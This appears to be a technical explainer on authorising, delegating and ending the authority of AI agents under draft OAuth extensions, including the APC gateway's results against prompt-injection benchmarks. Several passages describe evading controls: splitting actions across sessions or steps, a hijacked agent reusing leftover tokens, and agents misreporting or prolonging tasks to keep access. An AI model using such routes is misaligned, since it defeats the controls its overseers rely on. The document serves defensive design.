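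A server that generates permissions from text, or uses a model to help, can't guarantee the same result twice. McGuinness permits this but calls generation from free text alone the "least portable and most semantically fraught option". Such a server should disclose that its results can vary, and record its inputs so that someone can review the decision later. El Helou and colleagues' matcher falls between the two approaches because the agent proposes the scopes but a language model decides which to remove, so the result may not be reproducible.

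Narrowing makes the server's part predictable, but McGuinness leaves open how the agent turns plain language into a proposal. Suppose Alice asks for adjustments under $500, her agent proposes a ceiling of $5,000, and company policy limits agents to $1,000. A server that applies only fixed rules might reduce the ceiling to $1,000 every time, which is still twice what Alice wanted. Proposing too little is safer but still inconvenient. If the agent leaves out permission to read invoices, the server can't add it, and the agent has to submit a new request.

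McGuinness suggests a future registry that would link standard task types to permission templates, for industries that want different vendors to interpret tasks in the same way. Two accounting systems could then derive similar limits from "reconcile invoices" without each interpreting the phrase itself. This would suit routine work with an agreed meaning, but nobody has yet specified the registry.

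## What authority does a subtask receive?

An agent with authority for a whole task may give parts of the work to other agents. Alice's invoice agent might have a helper read and match the invoices, and keep the adjustments for itself. The helper then needs some of the agent's authority, but should preferably receive only what its part of the work requires.

McGuinness's Mission draft does not record which subtask a helper receives. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard (version 00, dated 6 July 2026 and expiring on 7 January 2027). McGuinness treats the way an agent splits up its task and chooses tools and helpers as the agent's own strategy, which grants no authority. A helper's token lists the parties through which authority has passed and the permissions that remain, but not the subtask. If the agent splits a reconciliation into July, August and September and gives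 all three months to one helper, the token shows a single helper with permission to read invoices.

Rewriting the plan therefore can't add a permission, but a permission also can't end when a subtask does or take its limits from the subtask. The subset rule would allow a helper's token to cover only July. But the request parameters McGuinness describes for narrowing a token are resource and scope, and neither can express a month, so the helper may well receive access to the whole quarter.

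### A helper's token in the Mission draft

Each permission entry in a Mission can include a delegation rule. Alice's permission to read invoices has this one:

```json
"delegation": {
  "max_depth": 2,
  "allowed_delegates": [{ "sub_profile": "ai_agent" }]
}
```

The agent can pass the permission down a chain of up to two helpers, provided each is an AI agent. Alice's permission to post adjustments has no delegation rule, so the agent can't pass it on. She approves the delegation rules with the rest of the Authority Set, and `authority_hash` covers them.

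The helper in the draft's example, `tool-runner-7`, gets its authority through Token Exchange:

1. The helper sends the agent's access token to the authorisation server. It also proves its own identity and shows that it holds its own cryptographic key.
2. The server checks that the Mission is still active.
3. It counts the helpers in the chain. The agent is at depth 0, so this helper is at depth 1.
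4. It tests each permission in the agent's token against the delegation rules. The read permission stays, with its date limits, and the write permission drops out.
5. It issues a new token that works only with the helper's key.

In shortened form, the new token looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "user_3p2q8mN1a0kV7tR",
  "client_id": "s6BhdRkqt3",
  "act": {
    "sub": "tool-runner-7",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
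  },
  "authorization_details": ["...the invoices.read entry..."],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "qVx7y2N0..." },
  "mission": { "id": "msn_8RfX2Lqv..." }
}
```

`sub` is still Alice and `client_id` is still the agent she approved. The helper appears only in `act`, the field that Token Exchange provides for the acting party. `cnf` contains a fingerprint of the helper's key, so someone who copies the token can't use it without that key. If this helper brought in another, the server would name the new helper at the top level of `act` and nest `tool-runner-7` inside it.

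Older software normally uses `client_id` to identify the program making the request. If the field stays fixed, an ERP system that does this will log the helper's actions as the agent's. McGuinness rejected changing `client_id` at each step because the token would no longer show which agent Alice had approved, and resource servers would still have to read `act` to learn the history. He therefore requires servers that support Missions to read `act`, and advises companies not to send helpers' tokens to servers that identify callers by `client_id` alone. This means an older ERP system may be able to work with the agent but not safely with its helpers.

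### How far and how widely authority can spread

The server applies the depth limit to the token it is about to issue. With Alice's delegation rule, the outcomes are:

| Who asks for a token | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that the invoice agent chose | 1 | Permission to read invoices |
| An AI agent that the helper chose | 2 | Permission to read invoices |
| An AI agent one step further down | 3 | Refusal, because no permission remains |
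| A program that isn't an AI agent | 1 | Refusal, because no permission remains |

If no authority remains for the subtask, the server must return an error instead of an empty token. The agent keeps its own authority, so it can try a different helper.

The list of permitted delegates can name particular programs as well as types. If an entry has a delegation rule but no such list, any program may receive the permission, up to the depth limit. The authorisation server must establish the helper's type itself, since otherwise any program could call itself an `ai_agent` and receive the permission. Alice's rule still admits every AI agent that the server recognises, whoever runs it.

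The depth limit also doesn't restrict the number of helpers. The invoice agent could give the read permission to fifty agents at depth 1 without breaking the rule. McGuinness suggests a stricter list of delegates, or the cap on how many times the server issues tokens for the Mission, which is 200 in Alice's case. That cap limits the number of helpers only roughly, because it also counts renewals. The example tokens last five minutes, so one helper working for five hours would need 60 of them.

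The credential that the Mission's server issues for a partner organisation carries no list of earlier helpers, and the depth count restarts at 0 on the partner's side. A limit of two therefore applies to each organisation separately, not to the whole route from Alice to the last helper.

### Authorising the whole group at once

*OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes subtasks in the authorisation process. It is an individual Internet-Draft intended as an experimental specification, not an adopted standard (version 02, dated 29 June 2026 and expiring on 31 December 2026). A *leading agent* splits the user's request into subtasks, picks a helper for each and obtains authority for the whole *task group*. In the draft's example, a user asks for health advice, and separate helpers collect the user's data, predict the user's health and write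 the advice.

If the leading agent knows all its helpers at the start, it can request one token that lists each helper with the servers it may use and its scopes. A resource server then checks that its own name and the helper's appear in the same entry. This avoids a separate token request for every helper.

If the leading agent chooses helpers during the task, the access token names the task instead of the helpers and identifies the leading agent's public key. The leading agent signs a *task credential* for each helper it selects, and the helper presents both the token and the credential to the resource server. The leading agent can therefore add a helper without going back to the authorisation server. But because the authorisation server doesn't approve the choice, a hijacked leading agent could appoint an attacker's program. McGuinness's list of permitted delegates would at least limit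 which helpers it could appoint.

An optional mode adds limits for the group and for each member. The authorisation server issues one group token and a separate token for each helper:

```text
group token:   resources r1, r2   operations read, update   100 calls
member token:  resource r1        operation read             20 calls
```

Each member's resources and operations must fall within the group's, and the members' call limits must add up to no more than the group's limit. Five members with 20 calls each would use up a group limit of 100. Capping the sum prevents the business trip from going over budget when the flight agent and the hotel agent each stay within their own limits. The server can divide a quota of 100 units into 60 for flights and 40 for the hotel, so the two agents don't need to share a running total. But the division is fixed. If the flight costs 65 and the hotel 30,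 the flight agent has to stop even though the total of 95 is within budget.

Song and colleagues also require the resource server to check that a member hasn't exceeded its call limit. This is easy if the member uses only one server, but two servers would need to share a counter. Otherwise, the member could make 20 calls to each.

### Narrowing a token without a server

In McGuinness's design, each new helper requires another request to the authorisation server. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a client that delegates part of its privileges to another application through a subordinate access token (individual draft, version 02, 6 July 2026, expiring on 7 January 2027). Some older token designs go further and let any holder narrow a token's permissions without involving a server.

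*Macaroons*, a token format from 2014, do this with a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash is a fingerprint that only someone with the right secret key can compute. Suppose a service issues a macaroon for its invoices, and two successive holders each add a restriction:

```text
s0 = HMAC(root key, token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "customer = cust_4471")
```

The helper receives the identifier, the two restrictions and `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`. When the helper presents the token, the service starts from its root key, repeats the calculation and checks that each restriction holds. To remove the customer restriction, the helper would need `s1`, which it can't work out from `s2`. It can add a third restriction, because that requires only `s2`. The agent still has its own broader token, so the protection depends on the agent sending the helper only the narrower one.

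The service needs the secret root key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also create new ones. This makes macaroons awkward when many organisations have to check the same token. *Biscuit* tokens use public-key signatures to avoid this problem. Each set of restrictions is a signed block that names the public key for the next block. To add restrictions, a holder creates a new key pair, signs the new block with the current private key, and passes on the token with only the new private key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain of blocks but can't issue a token.

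*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, an individual Internet-Draft that McGuinness cites in version 01, applies this kind of offline narrowing to agents. McGuinness links it to the finer limits on a tool's inputs that his own draft leaves to future work. For example, an agent that may pay any supplier up to $500 could give a helper a token for payments of up to $100 to three named suppliers.

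He objects that such a token lacks a durable record of an approved task and a server that checks the record before granting more authority. An issuer that takes no part in the narrowing can't check who the helpers are, count them or refuse a new one after Alice cancels the task. Offline narrowing is attractive where the issuer is slow or unreachable, as it is for the supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar purchasing agent. For a company that runs its own authorisation server, control over who receives authority seems worth the extra request.

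*Transaction Tokens*, a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, deals with the steps after a request reaches an organisation. When the helper asks the ERP system for an invoice, the system's front end may call an internal search service, which calls a storage service. A short-lived signed token passes along this route and identifies the user and the transaction. It can also fix details of the request, such as the invoice number, so that the storage service doesn't have to rely on the search service for them. The token describes a single request, not a subtask. McGuinness cites version 09 of the draft and leaves to future work a standard way to carry Mission details in the tokens, so the storage service might not receive any indication of which Mission the request belongs to.

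### Why narrowing doesn't stop harmful combinations

Suppose Alice's agent has one helper that may read confidential contracts and another that may email people outside the company. Each has less authority than the agent, and neither can do the other's job. But if the first helper passes a contract to the second, they can still leak it, even though every token is valid and no one has widened a permission.

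*Bounded Agents* proposes a system called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC) to catch such combinations. All tool calls go through a gateway outside the language model, and the gateway holds a signed record of the session. The record gives each agent a scope with four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its scope with the limits of the helper's role:

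```text
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

The helper keeps only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it is bound by every prohibition in either. The gateway records which types of action have occurred in the session. If `read` and `send_external` are a forbidden pair and one helper has read a contract, the gateway blocks another helper from sending an external email.

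An attacker can avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as reading a contract, writing its contents into a file and then sending the file to someone inside the company. APC can therefore also forbid a longer sequence in a particular order. Because APC doesn't examine what the email says, it is much simpler than tracking confidential text through a language model, but it blocks a harmless email along with a harmful one.

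APC also gives the chain budgets for delegation depth, irreversible effects, computing cost and potential damage, among other things. The organisation gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1. If the ceiling is 0.8 and the chain has already used 0.5, a helper can reach only resources that score 0.3 or less. Each helper inherits the total used by the agents above it, so delegation doesn't reset the budget.

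*Bounded Agents* proves two results about this design. One is that a helper can never reach a resource that was beyond the agent above it. This doesn't make the helper's authority a good fit for its subtask, because the proof also holds if the helper receives everything the agent has. The other is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if three assumptions hold:

- The list of forbidden combinations covers at least one pair of actions that each forbidden outcome needs.
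- The gateway considers actions one at a time, so two helpers can't slip through together.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.

The proof is that the first action of a forbidden pair is already in the history when the second arrives, so the gateway blocks the second. The first assumption is difficult to meet, because someone has to write the list. Each test domain needed three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences.

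### How well did APC do in tests?

The evaluation used three public benchmarks of attacks on agents. For InjecAgent and ASB, it checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool. For AgentDojo, it inserted the attacker's tool call into a live session after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
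|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| ASB | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

APC stopped data theft because theft usually takes two actions, one to get the data and one to send it. It did much worse on direct harm, where a single permitted action, such as a transfer to the wrong person, could cause the harm. The low figures for destruction and manipulation come mostly from a separate check that compares each action with the session's declared purpose.

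The protection was sensitive to mistakes in the rules. Removing one forbidden pair from the InjecAgent list raised the success rate for data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The stealthy attacks that survived on ASB used data-export tools mislabelled as ordinary writing tools. An existing rule would have blocked these attacks if the labels had been correct.

The gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed. Across 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every request that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those requests. In the banking tests, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

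These benchmarks provide little evidence about delegation. The evidence on chains of agents comes from 99 separate scenarios of two to eight steps, all of which gave the expected result. This confirms that the program follows its own rules, but it doesn't test the program against real groups of agents. The AgentDojo results also don't show that a session history is necessary, because both APC and Progent, which applies hand-written policies to tool calls, stopped every attack in the domains where *Bounded Agents* compared them.

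The design has two further gaps. An agent that reads a contract in one session and sends it in another gets past the rule, because the history covers only one session. A session's declared purpose can also lift the ban on a forbidden pair of actions if it explicitly includes both. If Alice asks for a summary of the contracts to be emailed to an outside lawyer, the gateway has to allow reading and sending together. An attacker who changes the recipient would then face only the other checks, including the rules about longer sequences, which a session's purpose can't switch off.

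### Delegation as a contract

A token contains the authority that existed when the server issued it. *Overlaying Governance* argues instead for working out a helper's authority at each request, from the relationships between people, agents and resources. Its model comes from contract law, where a *delegator* assigns a duty to a *delegate*, who performs it for an *obligee*. An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent under a further contract, with terms such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware".

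The paper builds this on relationship-based access control, in which a permission follows from links in a graph. A simplified graph for Alice's ledger could contain these links:

```text
(ledger, viewer, Alice)
(Alice,  delegate, invoice agent)
(invoice agent, delegate, helper)   condition: before 18:00
```

When the helper asks to read the ledger, software follows the links from the helper back to Alice and from Alice to the ledger, checking any conditions on the way. At 18:01 the last link is no longer valid, so the check fails. The check would also fail if Alice lost her own access to the ledger, even if nobody had changed the helper's permission.

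A company can keep its existing rules. An operator adds the delegation links to the company's graph, and an agent's action must then satisfy both the old and new rules. The paper limits agents mainly by resource, for example by letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets, on the grounds that nobody can list every action an agent might invent. It offers proofs that the combined model is sound and measurements of the model's speed on large synthetic graphs.

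This suits a company that already keeps its permissions in such a graph. It is less clear how it would work for a holiday in which the airline, the hotel and the traveller's agent have separate systems, because all three would need access to the same links. The software also does less than the contract analogy suggests. A graph can show that the helper may read the ledger, but not that it has done the reconciliation it was assigned.

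### Replacing a helper halfway through

Suppose `tool-runner-7` has matched 400 of 900 invoices when it starts making obvious mistakes, and the invoice agent tries to give the rest to another helper. The new helper can't use the old token, which works only with the old helper's key. The Mission draft requires it to get its own through Token Exchange. Alice's rule allows any AI agent, so she doesn't have to approve the change. If the rule had named only `tool-runner-7`, the server would reject the new helper's request, and adding another name would require a new approval.

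The replacement helper's depth also depends on which agent chooses it. If the invoice agent does, the replacement is at depth 1. If the failing helper hands the work on itself, the replacement is at depth 2 and still gets its authority through the agent that failed. In either case, the old helper's token may keep working for a few minutes, until it expires or someone withdraws it.

In Song and colleagues' system, a leading agent that chooses helpers as it goes can sign a credential for a new helper. But the draft doesn't describe a way to cancel a single credential, and cancelling the shared access token would stop both the old helper and the new one. If members have separate tokens, the leading agent can cancel the old helper's token and request another. The draft doesn't specify what happens to the old helper's unused calls. If it had made 12 of its 20 calls, the new helper should get 8.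 A server that counted only current tokens might allow 20 again, and repeated replacements could then take the group past its limit of 100.

APC's rules on combinations still apply when a helper is replaced, because the history belongs to the session, not the helper. If the old helper had read a confidential contract, the gateway would still stop its replacement from emailing outsiders. Otherwise an agent could escape the rule by changing helpers. The budget result is less helpful here, because it compares each agent with the ones above it in a chain and doesn't by itself limit what two helpers of the same agent can use in total.

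None of these records shows the replacement which invoices are finished, so the invoice agent has to keep track of that, perhaps with a new A2A task that refers to the old one. Repeating the matching would only waste time, but if the subtask had included posting adjustments, a replacement could post some of them twice with valid authority.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat this as part of delegation. In their view, delegating means transferring responsibility as well as authority, then monitoring the work and adjusting the arrangement as it goes. They distinguish tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can check the result and undo the effects. Invoice matching is easy to check and undo, so the agent can hand the remaining 500 invoices to a new helper and check a sample. Posted adjustments are harder to undo, so it would be safer to compare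 the ledger with the old helper's log before anyone continues.

According to Tomašev and colleagues, an agent with a subtask can do the work itself, use a subordinate agent whose abilities it knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. If a helper fails, the invoice agent faces the same choices, but now has half-finished work to hand over. The more background the replacement needs, the more private data the invoice agent must share with it, so an unfamiliar agent becomes a worse choice as the task goes on. In uncertain situations, Tomašev and colleagues favour calling in a person when a problem arises, rather than relying on checkpoints fixed in advance.

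Tomašev and colleagues are also concerned about helpers that carry out any instruction that doesn't break an obvious rule, because a small misunderstanding can then pass down a chain of agents unquestioned. If the invoice agent tells the replacement to "finish the remaining invoices" without saying that some of the first 400 are wrong, the replacement may leave the errors in place. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a human to confirm it. An authorisation server won't catch such a mistake, because the exchange for a misunderstood subtask is still valid.

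## What ends an agent's authority, and who decides that the task is done?

Alice approved the invoice reconciliation on 15 October 2026, and her approval expires on 31 December. If the agent finishes on 20 October, its authority can end then only if a person or system detects that the work is done. An *end condition* is an event or limit that ends an agent's authority. End conditions differ mainly in who can observe them and how easily someone could fake or hide them.

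| Trigger | Who can observe it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Any server with a clock | The agent proposes a date much later than the work needs |
| A number of uses | The server that counts them | The agent also uses a server that doesn't report to the counter |
| An exhausted budget | Whoever keeps the record of spending | An unreported payment makes the balance look too high |
| Revocation by a person | The authorisation server | The person doesn't know there is anything to revoke, or an intruder uses their login |
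| A change in circumstances | Whoever holds the relevant fact, such as an employer | The employer's records are wrong or out of date |
| Completion of the task | Usually the agent, sometimes a service or a person who inspects the result | The agent reports too early, too late or never |

An expiry date is the easiest condition to enforce because a server can check it without a report from anyone, but someone has to choose the date before the work starts. In the Mission draft, the agent proposes the date and Alice sees it on the approval screen. She may not know whether a quarter's invoices take a week or two months, and a date that is too early would interrupt the work. In *mission bound oauth profile*, a design essay related to the draft, the authorisation server brings forward any date later than the organisation's maximum allows before it asks for consent. This prevents very late dates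 but doesn't fit the date to the task.

Counts and budgets end an agent's authority after a set amount of activity, which may be more or less than the task needs. An agent that finishes the task under budget keeps the authority it hasn't used.

Under AAuth, an agent can lose its authority when its circumstances change. An *agent provider* issues the credential that identifies the agent, and can refuse to renew it if the agent's device fails a security check or its account closes. In version 10 of his draft (August 2026, since replaced by version 11), Hardt recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours for this credential. An auth token must not outlast the credential that the agent used to obtain it, so the agent's tokens would expire within a day even if no website learned of the change. However, a self-hosted agent can act as its own provider, in which case no independent party decides whether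 to renew the credential.

Completion is the end condition that best fits the task, but the authorisation server usually can't detect it. The server receives requests for tokens, and those could stop because the agent has finished, has crashed or is waiting for an answer.

### The three states of a Mission

The Mission draft by McGuinness (version 00, 6 July 2026, expiring on 7 January 2027) is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. It has no state for completed work:

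| State | What leads to it | Can the agent get new tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| `active` | A person approves the Mission | Yes, within its limits |
| `revoked` | A person or a policy ends it | No, permanently |
| `expired` | The expiry date passes | No, permanently |

Companion drafts may add states, so McGuinness requires software to treat every value except `active` as inactive, including values it doesn't recognise. If an ERP system written for these three states later received `suspended`, it would have to stop relying on the Mission.

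An agent can be refused another token while its Mission is still active. If the Mission reaches its limit of 200 token issues, the authorisation server refuses the next request with the same error code it uses for a revoked Mission, but the Mission stays active. An auditor therefore has to check the server's count as well as the Mission record.

The organisation must give Alice, the Approver (if that is someone else) or an administrator an authenticated way to revoke the Mission. They need only its identifier, so they can revoke it even when nobody holds a token for it. McGuinness doesn't standardise the format of this request because he regards it as internal administration.

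He doesn't include the agent among those who must be able to revoke a Mission. But an organisation may treat revoking a Mission's refresh token as revoking the Mission itself. OAuth lets a client revoke its own refresh token, so under this policy an agent could end its own Mission. The organisation must document the policy if it applies to routine token revocation. Otherwise, an agent that revoked a token for an ordinary technical reason could end its task by accident.

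### What remains after the last invoice

If the agent posts its last adjustment on 20 October, after five days of work, and nobody revokes the Mission, the agent keeps its authority for another 72 days.

The limit on the number of tokens issued reduces this exposure less than it may seem. If the agent used 40 of its 200 five-minute tokens for the reconciliation, the other 160 would still provide 13 hours and 20 minutes of access. Because the tokens don't have to be used consecutively, a hijacked agent could take one every night until the end of the year, post false adjustments of up to $500 each, and still have 88 tokens left.

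A lower limit would help, but someone would have to guess the right number in advance. A limit of 45 would leave only five tokens after this reconciliation, but would interrupt one that needed 46. An earlier expiry date has the same problem. The organisation can make a wrong guess about either less disruptive by making it easy to approve a new Mission when the agent runs out of tokens or time.

### Why success criteria don't end the Mission

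Alice sees the success criteria before she approves, but they grant no authority. McGuinness also forbids the server to use them to decide whether the agent has authority, so the server can't end the Mission because the agent has met the criteria, or refuse a token because it hasn't.

The success criteria are plain text whose meaning software can't rely on. The agent also submits them, so if they controlled the Mission's lifetime, it could propose a criterion that would never be met. The draft makes success criteria optional, whereas *mission bound oauth profile* requires at least one.

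Even honest readers could disagree about when "All Q3 invoices reconciled", a criterion in McGuinness's example, has been met. By 20 October, the agent may have reconciled every invoice in the system, but an invoice dated 28 September could still arrive in November. The task is over if Alice wanted only the existing invoices checked, but if she wanted late ones included, the agent still needs access, and the 31 December date may be sensible. A server can't determine from the wording which she meant.

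The organisation could write a more precise rule of its own. For example, software connected to the ERP system could count the unreconciled invoices each night and revoke the Mission after the count had been zero for a week. McGuinness allows revocation by policy, and this would be a company policy rather than an interpretation of the success criteria. It would also use the ERP system's data instead of the agent's report. But a count of zero would show only that the agent had marked the invoices as reconciled, not that it had matched them correctly.

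### Completion reported by an outside system

Chen and Su (2026), in *Policy, Lifecycle, and Intent Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests*, propose linking revocation directly to task completion. They aim to remove the authority that remains when a task ends before its token's fixed lifetime does. Their proposal is an individual Internet-Draft (version 01, April 2026, due to expire on 24 October 2026), not an adopted standard.

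They add a field called `lifecycle_binding` to a Rich Authorization Requests entry. For the invoices, it could look like this:

```json
"lifecycle_binding": {
  "type": "task_status_webhook",
  "task_id": "reconcile-q3-invoices",
  "termination_states": ["COMPLETED", "FAILED", "CANCELLED"]
}
```

The process has four steps:

1. The agent includes the field in its authorisation request.
2. The authorisation server records the link between the task and the grant it issues.
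3. When the task reaches one of the listed states, an external *task provider* notifies the server at a web address they have set up in advance.
4. The server must immediately revoke the grant and all its tokens.

A resource server that receives such a token must use a live check or a feed of revocations, and not rely on the token's expiry time alone.

If the task provider reports completion on 20 October, the 72 days of residual authority disappear. If the report never arrives, the token remains valid until its ordinary expiry date. Chen and Su acknowledge that the mechanism depends on reliable reporting, and they recommend mutual authentication and signed requests between the two systems. These measures can establish who sent a report but not whether it is true.

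Chen and Su allow either the accounting department or the agent's own platform to run the task provider. If the department runs it, the report of completion can come from people who have checked the books, but if the platform runs it, the agent may in effect be certifying that it has finished its own task.

The list of end states also needs care because the client supplies it. In one of Chen and Su's examples, a task to book a business trip lists `COMPLETED` and `CANCELLED_BY_USER` but no state for failure. If that task crashed, reporting the failure wouldn't trigger revocation. Spelling could also cause a problem, since A2A's final state is `CANCELED`, which doesn't match the example's `CANCELLED` unless someone translates between them.

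Another difficulty is that the server revokes the whole grant. If one grant covers both the invoice reconciliation and a separate payroll report, ending one task would also stop the other. An organisation that wants the tasks to end independently should request separate grants.

### Completion accepted by the user

Under AAuth, the person decides whether the task is done. In version 10, an agent that judges its task finished sends the Person Server a completion message with a summary. In Hardt's example, the holiday agent reports that it has booked return flights and ten nights across three cities in Japan for $4,850, and has emailed the itinerary.

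The Person Server shows this summary to the user. If the user accepts it, the mission ends permanently, and the Person Server must reject any further request under that mission. If the user replies with questions, the mission remains active. Hardt describes the user's acceptance of the summary as the most common way for a mission to end.

The user is well placed to judge whether the holiday matches the request, but the agent writes the summary. A hijacked agent that also booked a stranger's flight could leave that booking out. The Person Server logs the agent's token requests, so it could show the user a list of the services involved, and an unfamiliar airline on that list might reveal the problem. But the completion procedure calls only for the summary, and some of the log consists of the agent's own reports.

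The mission also remains active while the user reviews the summary. An agent that honestly reports on Friday that it has finished could keep its authority until the user reads the message on Monday. It would be safer to block new tokens during the review and restore access only if the user asks for more work.

Version 10 has no clear fallback if the user never replies. An approved mission must include the time of approval but need not include an expiry date, and Hardt leaves revoking missions to a companion specification. *AAuth-Mission* (2026), a separate draft from April, covers lifecycle management and an administrative interface. Without such an addition, a mission may remain active long after the holiday, although the tokens issued under it expire.

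### Completion in the Mission Status companion

Mission Status, an optional companion to McGuinness's core draft, adds operations to suspend, resume and complete a Mission. The core draft mentions these operations but doesn't specify who may declare the work complete.

Two related design essays suggest that the agent wouldn't have the final say on whether its task is done. *Why a Mission Authority Server* describes a separate server that holds the Mission record and lets authorised users and administrators perform lifecycle operations. *mission bound oauth profile* refers to a "client-completion-advisory rule", whose name implies that the server may consider an agent's report of completion but doesn't have to act on it.

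The state `completed` has a second use in *mission bound oauth profile*. If Alice approves a new Mission with broader authority, the server marks the old one as completed when the new one begins. The reconciliation may be only half finished then, so an auditor shouldn't treat every completed Mission as finished work.

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who reports completion | Who decides that authority ends | What happens without a report |
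|---|---|---|---|
| McGuinness, core draft | Nobody | An authorised person or a policy | The Mission remains active until its expiry date |
| Chen and Su | The external task provider | The authorisation server, automatically | The token's expiry date is the fallback |
| Hardt, version 10 | The agent | The user | The mission remains active |
| Mission Status | Left open in the core draft | Left open in the core draft | The Mission's expiry date still applies |

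### Should an agent's own report count?

An agent may report completion too early because it has misunderstood the task or skipped the difficult part. It may also report late and keep its access in the meantime. Both are reasons not to let an agent certify its own work, but they don't justify ignoring its report.

Suppose the agent reports that it has finished after reconciling only 600 of 900 invoices. If the server ends its authority, Alice has incomplete accounts and may need to approve another Mission, but the false report hasn't given the agent any additional access. If the agent instead never reports completion, it can keep using its existing authority.

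A server can reduce an agent's authority when the agent reports that its task is done, as long as the server doesn't treat the agent's silence as a reason to extend that authority. The expiry date and other limits should still apply if the agent claims to need more time. This rule is better than requiring independent proof before authority can end, because it lets an honest agent give up access it no longer needs.

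The agent's report is much weaker as evidence that the work is correct. If Alice closes the accounts because the agent reported success, the 300 missing invoices could cause harm. She should check the result even if the server has already withdrawn the agent's access.

Ending authority too early can also cause damage when a task has several dependent steps. For example, an agent might cancel an incorrect journal entry and lose access before it posts the replacement. McGuinness notes that revoking a Mission doesn't undo completed actions, so someone would need new authority to repair the accounts. An attacker could cause this kind of damage by sending a false completion report, so the server has to authenticate the sender even when a report can only remove authority.

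An agent can also prolong a task without making a false statement, for example by rechecking invoices or waiting for late ones. It would be hard to tell whether this was careful work or an attempt to keep access. A firm end date works better than trying to judge the agent's motives. If Alice wants the extra work, she can approve a new Mission for it.

### Purchases and permissions that run out

Completion is easier to detect when the task is a purchase. In Alice's $100 payment to Bob, the bank both makes the transfer and enforces her permission, so it can mark the permission as used in the same operation. A second request then fails even if the agent never reports that the first succeeded.

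Permissions that run out predate AI agents. In 1997, Thomas and Sandhu proposed task-based authorisation controls, in which permissions become active and inactive as a task progresses. A traditional access rule specifies a subject, an object and an action. Their model adds a usage limit and an *authorisation step*, which is similar to a signature on a paper form. Each use of a permission counts towards its limit, and the permission becomes inactive when the limit is reached.

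For Alice's payment, the rule could be:

```text
subject:  Alice's agent
action:   transfer $100 to Bob
uses:     1
step:     Alice's approval of this payment
```

After the transfer, no uses remain. A token that lets the agent repeat the transfer until the token expires has no such limit. Counting tokens wouldn't solve the problem either, because one token may allow several transfers.

The bank can handle failed payments and simultaneous requests by reserving the use before it pays, as with a shared budget, and releasing it only if the payment definitely failed.

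A separate authorisation server needs a report from the bank or seller. AAuth provides part of this process for purchases that a person has to confirm. In an example from Hardt, a booking service asks the user to confirm payment on its website. The agent sends the link through the Person Server, which can report only that the user has engaged with the request. To learn whether the confirmation is complete, the agent has to check a separate address at the booking service.

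Hardt therefore relies on the party that can see the event. But the booking service sends the payment confirmation to the agent, not directly to the Person Server, so the confirmation doesn't by itself end the mission. Chen and Su's `lifecycle_binding` could solve this problem if the payment system acted as the task provider and notified the authorisation server. It may be safer for the payment system to report the payment than the seller, since a dishonest seller could benefit from keeping permission to charge again.

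The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed *mandates* to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. A signature can prove that the user approved a purchase, but it stays valid if someone copies the mandate. To prevent a second purchase, the system that accepts the mandate also has to record that the agent has used it.

Usage limits work less well for the invoice task because nobody knows in advance how many adjustments it will need, or how many times the agent will need to open the same invoice. When an agent books a holiday, paying for the flight uses up its permission to buy the flight but doesn't complete the task, since it may still need authority to book a hotel and, later, to get a refund.

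### Pausing authority

Sometimes a person wants to stop an agent without ending its task. Alice might notice an odd adjustment and want time to investigate, or the agent might have finished and be waiting for her review. A pause would stop the agent from getting new tokens, but it could resume later.

Pausing an agent's work doesn't necessarily pause its authority. An agent whose A2A task is waiting for input may still have a working token. Conversely, suspending a Mission stops new tokens from being issued for the task, but the agent could continue any work that needs no token.

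The OAuth working group discussed a similar state in January 2025 for Token Status List, then a draft for publishing whether tokens are valid. According to Tschofenig (2025), in *Minutes interim-2025-oauth-02*, one participant said that many enterprise systems avoid the existing suspended status for certificates because it is too complex. Another argued that "OK" and "revoked" were enough for the standard, and that deployments could add other values. A third said that suspension could be useful when, for example, a phone is lost and the situation is still unclear.

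Tschofenig agreed that the standard should have few values, but noted that the choice depends partly on how hard it is to restore a suspended token compared with issuing a new one. Replacing a single token is often simple, but revocation during a long agent task could require another approval and new tokens for several helpers, which makes the case for suspension stronger.

Keeping the pause in the Mission record also avoids some of the complexity of suspending and restoring each token separately. The server can change one state and refuse all new tokens for the task. Tokens already in use may keep working for a short time, but the server doesn't have to restore them later because the agent can request new ones when the Mission resumes.

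If the agent receives only a general error, it can't tell that the refusal is temporary, and it may abandon the task or ask Alice to approve a new Mission. *mission bound oauth profile* therefore adds the Mission's state to the error, so the agent can wait if the Mission is `suspended` rather than `revoked`. Version 10 of AAuth has only `active` and `terminated` missions, so it has no standard way to express this difference.

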